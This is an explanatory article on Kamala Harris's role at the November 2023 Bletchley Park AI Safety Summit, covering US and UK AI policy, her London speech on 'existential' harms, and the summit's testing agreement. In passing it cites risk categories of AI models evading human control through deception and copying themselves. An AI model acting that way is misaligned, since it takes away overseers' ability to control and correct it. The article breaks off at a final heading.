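# Kamala Harris at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, November 2023

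## The summit, US AI policy and Harris's role before November 2023

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate about 50 miles from London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Kamala Harris, Vice President under Joe Biden, represented the United States on the second day. She spent the first day in London, where she argued in a speech at the US Embassy that AI safety has to cover the harm AI already does to people as well as threats to humanity as a whole. In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing AI models.

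The British hosts had planned their meeting around a narrower set of risks than that.

### How Britain framed the summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), Sunak said beside Biden at the White House that the two had agreed to work together on AI safety.

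His officials then restricted the subject to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. They covered only two dangers: misuse, as when an attacker gets a model's help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where AI systems act in ways that people cannot direct or stop. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to others. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, explains that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already working on AI's other harms, and that the British did not want to duplicate that work. The summit also included nine countries with no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, as Michael Frank, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Among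 them were China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) made a fuller argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He granted that some experts think humanity will never lose control of AI, and he told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk. But he argued that leaders had to act, mainly by testing AI models, because losing control would have "incredibly serious" consequences and many of the people building the technology were themselves warning about it. At that point only the developers were testing their models, while competing to build the best ones fastest, and Sunak held that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He announced a British AI Safety Institute to do the testing. He declined to rush into legislation because, he said, nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand.

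About 150 people attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The first day was for the wider group of ministers, officials, companies, academics and civil society. The programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. Another four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The agenda therefore included present harms, but only in one of the four risk roundtables, and only harms that frontier models might cause.

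On the second day Sunak convened a much smaller group, which included Harris. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described plans for a session where a few governments and international bodies would discuss priorities for the next five years, followed by one that included the leading companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the day's talks on testing models before release, does not include China among its participants, but lists ten other countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meanwhile, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and her colleagues led talks among other ministers.

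### The Bletchley Declaration

The participating governments had agreed their joint statement before Harris reached Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted it on the first day.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories addressed everyday harm before catastrophe. They noted that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, health care and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight and deceptive content among the issues that need attention, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". For frontier AI, they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", though the text never uses the words "extinction" or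 "existential". They attributed this potential to misuse and problems of control, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

The Declaration therefore included the concerns of both sides of the argument about AI risk, but its agenda for further work covers only frontier risk. It calls for a shared scientific understanding of that risk and for policies in each country to address it, including safety testing and more openness from developers. For the broad range of other risks, the governments pointed to existing international forums, a division of labour the British had proposed from the start. The Declaration imposed no binding duties. The signatories resolved to cooperate, encouraged companies to be transparent, and left each country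 free to classify risks under its own laws.

### The dispute over which risks come first

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "existential". In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical sense, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By that definition, a cyber attack that shuts down a country's hospitals is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. Politicians and officials in 2023 used the word more loosely. Stickings (2023) reported in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* that a White House official who briefed reporters before Harris's trip spoke of "catastrophic threats such as cyber attacks or bioweapons" and said that people often call these existential. In London, Harris used the word in a third sense, for disasters in a single person's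 life.

Sunak was the most prominent politician to make AI's extreme risks a central concern. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported this focus. He told reporters that it would be too late to start discussing the risks on the eve of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a theorised AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. But he also asked for equal attention to near-term problems such as bias and disinformation, which he described as no less important.

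Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was advising the European Commission, answered that AI "is already causing problems in the present" and called for democratic regulation and independent oversight. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the term "frontier". In July 2023 he called it a moving target that "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was referring to the industry's definition, under which a frontier model must exceed the best existing ones. The British definition also covered models that matched the best, so it included the leading products of the day. It would still have missed most of the older, simpler software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a benefit.

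In practice, people disagreed about whether attention to one set of risks takes it away from the other. According to ITPro Today, many researchers and campaigners suspected that talk of superintelligence distracted policymakers from laws on existing problems, and that Sunak was courting technology companies. The guest list added to these suspicions. Most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit met at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley Park. Some of them saw a corporate takeover of the idea of AI safety, according to Frank's debrief for CSIS.

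The claim is hard to test, and that week's events offer evidence for both sides. On 30 October the G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies and Biden signed an order that dealt at length with discrimination and workers' rights, so concern about frontier AI had not stopped other work. Britain's approach gives the critics more support, since Sunak warned of grave danger but was in no hurry to regulate. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and do nothing about it.

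The delegates at Bletchley did not agree on which risks should come first. The British chair recorded a range of views, along with the observation that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones. The roundtable on loss of control judged the systems of 2023 "relatively easily controlled" and no existential risk. The case for putting extinction first therefore rested on models that did not yet exist, so it relied heavily on Hassabis's point about lead time.

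### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris spoke in London. A new order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Reporters tended to present the order as the practical American answer to British talk of doom. That is half right. Among the eight principles at the head of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) are support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. But the reporting duties that Biden placed on AI developers had to do with large-scale danger. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are large models trained on broad data that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy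 or public health. The order gives three examples:

- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, for powerful cyber attacks;
- evading human control or oversight by deception.

Until officials worked out detailed criteria, companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to disclose its location and computing power.

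For each model, companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Those results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. At the signing ceremony, Biden (2023) said in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* that companies would have to prove that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. That is stronger than the reporting provisions, which require a company to hand over its test results but give the government no power to block a release.

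Federal agencies got many tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and White House science officials were to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. To address everyday harms, Biden promised guidance to keep landlords, federal contractors and benefits programmes from using biased tools. He also promised best practices for AI in criminal justice and a study of AI's effect on the labour market.

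The two governments' positions look closer in the order and the British plans than they did in the speeches. Both governments wanted developers of the most powerful models to share test results, and both were concerned about weapons and loss of control. Unlike the British, the Americans also addressed bias, fraud and jobs in the same document.

### Harris's work on AI before the trip

By November 2023, Harris had been publicly involved in AI policy for some months. In May, she called in the chief executives of leading AI companies for a meeting. The White House later credited that meeting with producing voluntary commitments from 15 companies to develop AI safely, securely and transparently. The commitments included building ways for people to tell whether audio or an image was AI-generated. It is difficult to say how far Harris was responsible for the commitments, since the credit comes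 from her own administration.

Harris met leaders from consumer protection, labour and civil rights groups on 12 July to discuss the risks of AI (the date comes from a photograph caption in Newsday's *Harris will attend an AI summit at a UK estate*). She argued that Americans do not have to choose between innovation and consumer protection. Broadly the same constituencies later felt shut out of Bletchley Park, and an unnamed person familiar with the matter told reporters that Harris's staff had helped to get civil society leaders invited. Those due to attend included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deb Raji, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

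When Harris introduced Biden at the signing on 30 October, she named algorithmic discrimination, violations of data privacy and deepfakes as "predictable threats". She did not mention extinction or loss of control. Her emphasis in London two days later was therefore not new.

Observers differ on how much of the policy was hers. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, called her the public face of several White House actions on AI. Chakravorti, in *If Kamala Harris was the czar of anything it would be AI*, went further, crediting her with "actual fingerprints on AI policy". Both were writing during the 2024 presidential campaign, when people were looking for accomplishments to attribute to her. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, was more cautious in R Street Institute's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat*. He thought she had been active in the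 process but found it hard to know exactly which policies she was directly responsible for.

It is not clear why Harris went to Britain instead of Biden. The White House's announcement described the trip as building on her leadership on AI policy but did not explain his absence. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* reported that the White House had confirmed she would attend for one day in his place, and that Downing Street had to deny that world leaders were snubbing Sunak. The leaders of France, Germany and Canada were also not expected to attend, according to the same article. One official told Stickings that Harris would "reassert US global leadership on AI" and rally other countries behind the American approach. Sunak had called the summit partly to establish Britain as a leader in AI.

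## The London speech of 1 November and its argument about existential threats

Harris spoke at the US Embassy from 1.44 to 1.59 p.m. to around 250 guests from companies, civil society, universities and other governments. These details come from *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), the notes one reporter took for the whole press corps.

### The argument

Harris began by arguing that leaders in government, civil society and business have a duty to make sure AI spreads in a way that protects the public from harm and lets everyone share its benefits. She then turned to the threats that concerned Sunak. According to the White House transcript, she named AI-enabled cyberattacks on a scale nobody has seen before and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these threats existential because they could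 endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound "without question" and said they demand global action.

The speech became controversial because Harris then argued that other threats are "currently causing harm" and, to many people, "also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws a senior off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracy when people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that a definition of AI safety has to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

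Both threats to humanity that Harris described, the cyberattack and the weapon, involve people misusing AI. She did not mention loss of control, although both the Bletchley programme and Biden's executive order covered it and many of the scientists warning of extinction had it in mind.

The wording was deliberate. Before the speech, a White House official told the press pool that Harris often asks "existential to whom?" The official said that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while present harms can feel existential to individuals, and that Harris wanted action on both. Two Democrats in Congress, Markey and Jacobs (2023), had also pressed her to take this line, asking her in a letter dated the day before to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit.

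### The four examples

Harris named no victims, companies or police forces. Two of the people she described resemble groups she had spoken of before. In her May 2023 *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), she recalled her work as California's attorney general to protect women and girls, and to protect seniors from online scammers. Some of her four examples match real cases much more closely than others.

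Becker's, a trade publication for health insurers, took Harris's example of a senior losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm as a criticism of the industry. The best-known case of this kind reached court two weeks after the speech, when families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They alleged that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the families' contract claims proceed but did not rule on whether the algorithm was at fault. The case only partly matches Harris's example, since the patients lost payment for nursing care but kept their plans.

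A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Tennessee had unlawfully ended Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, for thousands of residents, partly because of errors in the state's automated eligibility system. But that system was conventional software, which few people would call AI.

Harris's example of the woman and the deepfakes closely matches a real case. James Strahler, a man from Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He sent them nude images of themselves, some real and some AI-generated, and threatened them with rape, citing their home addresses. He also sent a fake sexual video of one woman to her co-workers. In April 2026 he was convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law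 against publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under it. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported a sentence of 15 years. Strahler had also made sexual images of children, so the sentence does not show what the punishment would be for threats with deepfakes alone.

Since May 2026, the same law has required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request (Dennison, 2026, *Prosecutor explains how to combat revenge porn and deepfakes*). But experts told Michigan Public that these cases are getting harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

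Harris's example of a father wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition is close to the case of Robert Williams, except that no court convicted Williams. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a poor surveillance image of a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone.

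By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and in government tests in 2019, many of the algorithms then on sale misidentified Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. Police were also to blame because they had skipped basic checks such as confirming an alibi. Such arrests have continued. In April 2025 New York police jailed Trevis Williams for two days over an offence, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter.

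**The public and the flood of disinformation.** Of the speech's examples, this one has the least support from later events. The danger was real, since in January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. But when the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the elections of 2024, they found no deceptive intent in half of them and judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated.

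These findings concern fake images, audio and video in one year's elections. Later experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain point to a different problem. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

### The two meanings of "existential"

Angus Colwell heard the speech at the embassy and attacked it the next day in *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (The Spectator Australia, 2023). He argued that people already throw seniors off their plans, spread lies and lock up the innocent without help from AI. That is true, but an automated system can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, as Tennessee's did. His more serious complaint was that "not everything is about civil rights" and that sometimes the issue is that badly programmed technology might kill everyone.

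The logical problem behind this complaint is that Harris used "existential" in two senses. If the word has its technical meaning, her first three examples do not qualify. If it means a disaster in somebody's life, they do, but so do a house fire and a cancer diagnosis, and the word no longer identifies anything special about AI. Either way, a shared label is no reason to give both kinds of harm the same priority.

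Governments need the distinction when they decide what to work on first. A city can release and compensate a man it wrongly jailed, but nobody can make up for an extinction. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

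In Harris's defence, she did not rank the threats. She called the present harms "additional" and said only that they *feel* existential. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went much further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, naming wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography as the real threat and dismissing extinction as imaginary. Harris was arguing about what the term "AI safety" should cover, and she hardly needed the word "existential" to do so. If leaders have a duty to protect the public from harm, as she said at the start, then wrongful arrests are a safety issue whether or not they feel existential.

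The objection is therefore stronger against her wording than against her conclusion. But her conclusion alone gives little guidance on priorities. An agency with a limited budget still has to choose between testing whether models can help people make bioweapons and auditing benefits software, and Harris offered no criterion for doing so.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, rejected the contrast between present and future that her speech relied on. He told reporters that companies were already training models up to 50 times more powerful than the current ones, so the risks from frontier AI were near-term too.

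### Whether present harms can add up to an existential one

Philosophers have since offered a better link between Harris's two kinds of threat than she did. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, the one usually discussed, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

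She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A local failure spreads through the connections between economic, political and military systems, and feedback amplifies it. Past some threshold, a small further push abruptly changes the whole system. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

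On this view, disinformation and biased surveillance could contribute to an existential risk in the technical sense, because they erode the institutions a society needs to get through a crisis. Harris's question about democracy comes closest to this idea. Her other three questions were about what a harm means to the person who suffers it, and she never argued that such harms add up. Kasirzadeh also grants that not every social risk has existential implications, and one pensioner's insurance dispute would be hard to fit into Kasirzadeh's account. Kasirzadeh describes a possible pathway but doesn't estimate its probability, and the modest effect of deepfakes on the 2024 elections is some evidence that public debate won't break down as fast as she imagines.

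### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many people who welcomed Harris's speech believed that talk of extinction distracts from the harms she listed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines and the opening lines of the articles, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

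Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In the second, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

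Gilardi concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is close to Harris's own position. But the experiments measured what members of the public think just after reading a few headlines. They cannot settle the complaints of the Bletchley summit's critics, which were about invitations, agendas and ministers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

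Harris may also have had the better political tactics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for groups that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

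### Companies, regulation and the "false choice"

Later in the speech, Harris turned from risks to the companies that create them. She said that commercial interests were deciding how to build, train, test and secure large language models, and that those decisions could affect all of society. The companies had made voluntary commitments, for instance to report vulnerabilities in their models and to keep the models secure from bad actors. Harris called these commitments a minimum baseline and "an initial step". Citing history, she argued that without regulation and strong oversight "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She therefore wanted Congress to legislate, and added that consumer protection and privacy laws already applied to AI companies.

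She did not say which history she meant, but she was probably referring to social media. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) drew that comparison, noting that efforts to oversee the platforms had languished for years. Her claim is hard to dispute because she qualified it with "some".

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average was little more than half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft. A company could score low because it had not disclosed its security measures, even if it had them. Still, outsiders could not confirm that most companies had done what they promised, which supports Harris's view that promises were only a start.

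She also rejected "the false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation", a phrase she had used with consumer and labour groups in July. She was right that a country can do both, but safety rules can still cause delay or expense, as Harris partly conceded when she asked for legislation that strengthens safety "without stifling innovation". The slogan does not help legislators decide how much of either to accept for a given protection.

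### How reporters read the speech

Journalists drew opposite headlines from the same text. On the morning of the speech, Hughes (2023), in *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk*, previewed it in The Independent under a headline about an "'existential' AI threat". After she had spoken, The Independent ran *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*. This may be partly because the excerpts the White House released in advance skipped from "feel existential" to "Accordingly", omitting all four examples.

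News outlets treated the word "existential" differently. The Reuters report *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) stressed the breadth of her concerns. The Indonesian site VOI ran nearly the same text under the title *Kamala Harris Proposes AI Security Initiative And Warns Of Existential Threats*. The New York Times applied the term to present harms in its headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which the White House included in its own round-up of the coverage.

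Commentators disagreed just as much about where she stood. ETCentric's *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023) reported her warning that existential threats are very real and presented it as the prevailing view of the governments at the summit. Politico's reporters described the speech as "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit" in an article that the campaign group Tech Oversight Project later reprinted as *FLASHBACK* (2024). Colwell placed her among those who think that fear of extinction is a cover for the real problem of bias. In July 2024, when she was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* quoted the same speech as evidence that she took the existential risks seriously.

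Politico's reading is the best supported. White House officials confirmed to its reporters that Harris had intentionally included the passage on present harms, and the background note to the press pool contrasted her view with that of people who want an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. Transformer was right that she acknowledged a danger to humanity's existence, but she gave it a few sentences and did not say how likely she thought it was.

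## Harris at Bletchley Park on 2 November: the closed sessions and the press remarks

Sunak welcomed Harris to 10 Downing Street on the evening of 1 November, a few hours after her speech. Reporters had less than three minutes with them. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (Harris, 2023), Sunak called her a leader on AI and her speech "incredibly significant". She thanked him for hosting the summit. Bilbassy-Charters, the pool reporter, asked whether they supported a ceasefire in Gaza, as the protesters outside were demanding, but neither answered.

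Hamas had attacked Israel less than four weeks earlier, and the war in Gaza competed with AI for Harris's time and the press's attention throughout the trip. The two governments' accounts of the Downing Street meeting put different subjects first. The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) started with AI and named bias and disinformation among the risks discussed. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) covered Israel, Gaza and Ukraine before AI.

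### The day at Bletchley Park

The main source for Harris's movements the next day is *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023), by Erica L. Green of The New York Times. Harris reached the mansion at 11.54 a.m., the last of the leaders to arrive. As she walked up, a reporter shouted a question about whether the summit would make a difference. "I do. I do. We're working together," she replied. She did not answer a follow-up about whether AI would "exterminate us". It would be unfair to read much into her silence, since she was on her way to a photo call. The pool recorded no other question about extinction that day.

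About 15 minutes later she stood front and centre in a group photograph with 22 others. They included European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, UN secretary-general António Guterres and Giorgia Meloni of Italy, the only G7 head of government besides Sunak to attend in person. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta and James Manyika of Google were also in the photograph.

The first session was for political leaders. Harris sat to Sunak's right at a circular table with about half a dozen others, while the leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part by video. Officials let one pool reporter in for the start. Sunak praised the American initiatives on AI in his opening remarks, but Harris did not speak before the press had to leave.

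She then met Guterres for about 20 minutes. A White House official described the meeting as a "priority" for her. The official account, *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Secretary General* (Harris, 2023), records that they discussed Gaza, Ukraine and Haiti, and does not mention AI. The second session, which added company executives and civil society representatives, was closed to reporters throughout.

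### What the White House said she would say

Most of what is known about Harris's message in the closed sessions comes from a background note by an unnamed White House official, which Green sent round at 1.19 p.m. The first session had been under way for at least half an hour by then, but the official still wrote in the future tense. The note describes what Harris planned to say and is not a record of her words.

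In the first session, according to the note, she would insist on managing the full spectrum of AI risks. She would ask the other leaders to act with the United States in three areas:

- standards and tools for telling authentic government content from material that AI has generated or altered;
- measures to stop lenders, landlords, medical professionals and others with power over people's lives from using discriminatory algorithms;
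- the creation of AI safety institutes like the new American one.

The official's list of the full spectrum of threats was shorter than the one in Harris's London speech. It included threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy" but not to humanity as a whole. The official may simply have been summarising. But if Harris used the same list with the leaders, her message to them was narrower than her speech at the embassy and further from Sunak's.

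The official said Harris would be more pointed with the companies in the second session. She would repeat her London point that their decisions could affect all of society, and tell them they had a responsibility to put the public ahead of profit. She would also argue that no conversation about AI's future should sideline workers, civil rights advocates, researchers or the communities AI affects.

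Harris later said only that the conversations had been "robust" and had covered a lot of ground. Six days after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the event, which points had been hardest to agree. According to the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he named some unresolved themes but declined to discuss "individual contributions in closed sessions".

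### The second day's outcomes

The main result was an arrangement for governments to help test new AI models before companies release them. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" in his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). The UK government wrote in its summary as chair that the participants had "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models".

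The statement they agreed, which the UK government published, is more cautious. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own capacity for testing. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so securely, and to develop common standards "in due course". The statement contains no deadlines or penalties.

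Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the arrangement was not a law and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had entered it in good faith. Britain had asked only for access to the models in the form that the public would have, not for their weights. He considered that enough for the planned tests, which he said were for the most extreme risks. The agreed text also mentions "significant societal harms", which left room for some of Harris's concerns, but Clifford's description suggests that the British did not intend to start with those harms.

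The United States had a larger part than the British presentation implied. Eight of the nine developers Clifford's team had invited were American. Seven of these had been the first to make voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer, and the eighth was Elon Musk's xAI. The ninth developer was Mistral, a French company. The governments also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries", which left most of the work to the United States.

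Sunak said the partnership was possible because he and Harris had decided to set up safety institutes in their two countries. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Britain's had grown out of a task force that had been hiring for months, whereas the American one had only just been announced. On 8 November, Emran Mian, the senior British official responsible for digital technologies, was still calling the American institute "the safety institution that they may create".

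The countries at the summit also agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea and France agreed to hold the next summits. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa.

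According to the chair's summary, some participants wanted to go further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, as Harris had argued in London. Others proposed that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or should begin testing while a model is still in training. The British did not identify who made these suggestions, so they cannot be attributed to Harris. The participants left all these proposals for later summits.

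### The press remarks

Harris spoke to the press pool for about 20 minutes before leaving for the airport. The White House transcript is titled *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (Harris, 2023).

She began by praising Sunak's leadership but soon turned to her own government's. She said Biden's executive order was intended as a model for other nations and added, "potentially immodestly", that the United States had taken bold action that was "inspiring and instructive" to others. Governments in particular had to act, she said, because they are responsible for public safety, public education and public health. She later argued that national action would not be enough and countries had to act together, because any country's AI laws will affect tens of millions of people beyond its borders.

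As evidence of international support, she cited the G7's code of conduct and the 30 countries that had joined the American position on military AI. She also said that she and Sunak had discussed cooperation between the two safety institutes, and that this would be part of the follow-up to the summit. She did not say how the institutes would divide the work.

Harris described the American role in the closed sessions in surprisingly forceful terms, saying that part of it had been "to require" that participants appreciate the full spectrum of risks. As a guest at the summit, the United States had no power to require this of the others. The governments had also partly accepted her point already, since they had acknowledged present harms in the Bletchley Declaration, though they had left them out of its agenda for further work.

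Harris then restated her argument about existential threats and went further than she had in her London speech. There she had said only that present harms "feel existential" to many people, which left the technical meaning of the term unchanged. At Bletchley she said that leaders should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", and that the definition itself may differ depending on who is involved. Making the term's meaning depend on the victim is harder to defend, because two governments could agree to prioritise existential threats and have entirely different dangers in mind. She was speaking without a script, however, and no reporter asked her to explain.

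Reporters asked 12 questions, counting follow-ups. Three were about AI, seven about Gaza or its effect on American voters, and two about a bill on aid to Israel and Ukraine. Harris refused to attach conditions to American support for Israel and would not say whether a refugee camp that Israel had bombed was a legitimate target. She said "unequivocally" that Palestinians forced out of Gaza had a right to return home.

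Two of the three questions about AI were on disinformation, with elections due in Britain and the United States in 2024. Harris called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. She said that false information was not new, but that technology spreads it faster and AI can make it very hard to tell fact from fiction. She drew on her time on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. That experience gave her some authority on the subject, though the Russian operation she described long predated the AI tools she was warning about.

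When the reporter asked what could be done before the next election, Harris gave no specifics, saying, "We're going to do everything we can." She could have mentioned the standards for authenticating government content that her officials had listed in the background note a few hours earlier.

She also said, based on the summit and her other talks with heads of state, that disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of "most leaders". The British records support a slightly weaker claim. The chair's summary mentions "several attendees" who raised interference in elections. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which covers the parallel talks among ministers, reports that "some ministers" were concerned about deepfakes and coming elections, and that the chairs concluded the area needed rapid joint action by governments and industry. The concern was therefore common at Bletchley,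 but it is impossible to confirm that most leaders shared it.

### An "equal voice" for civil society

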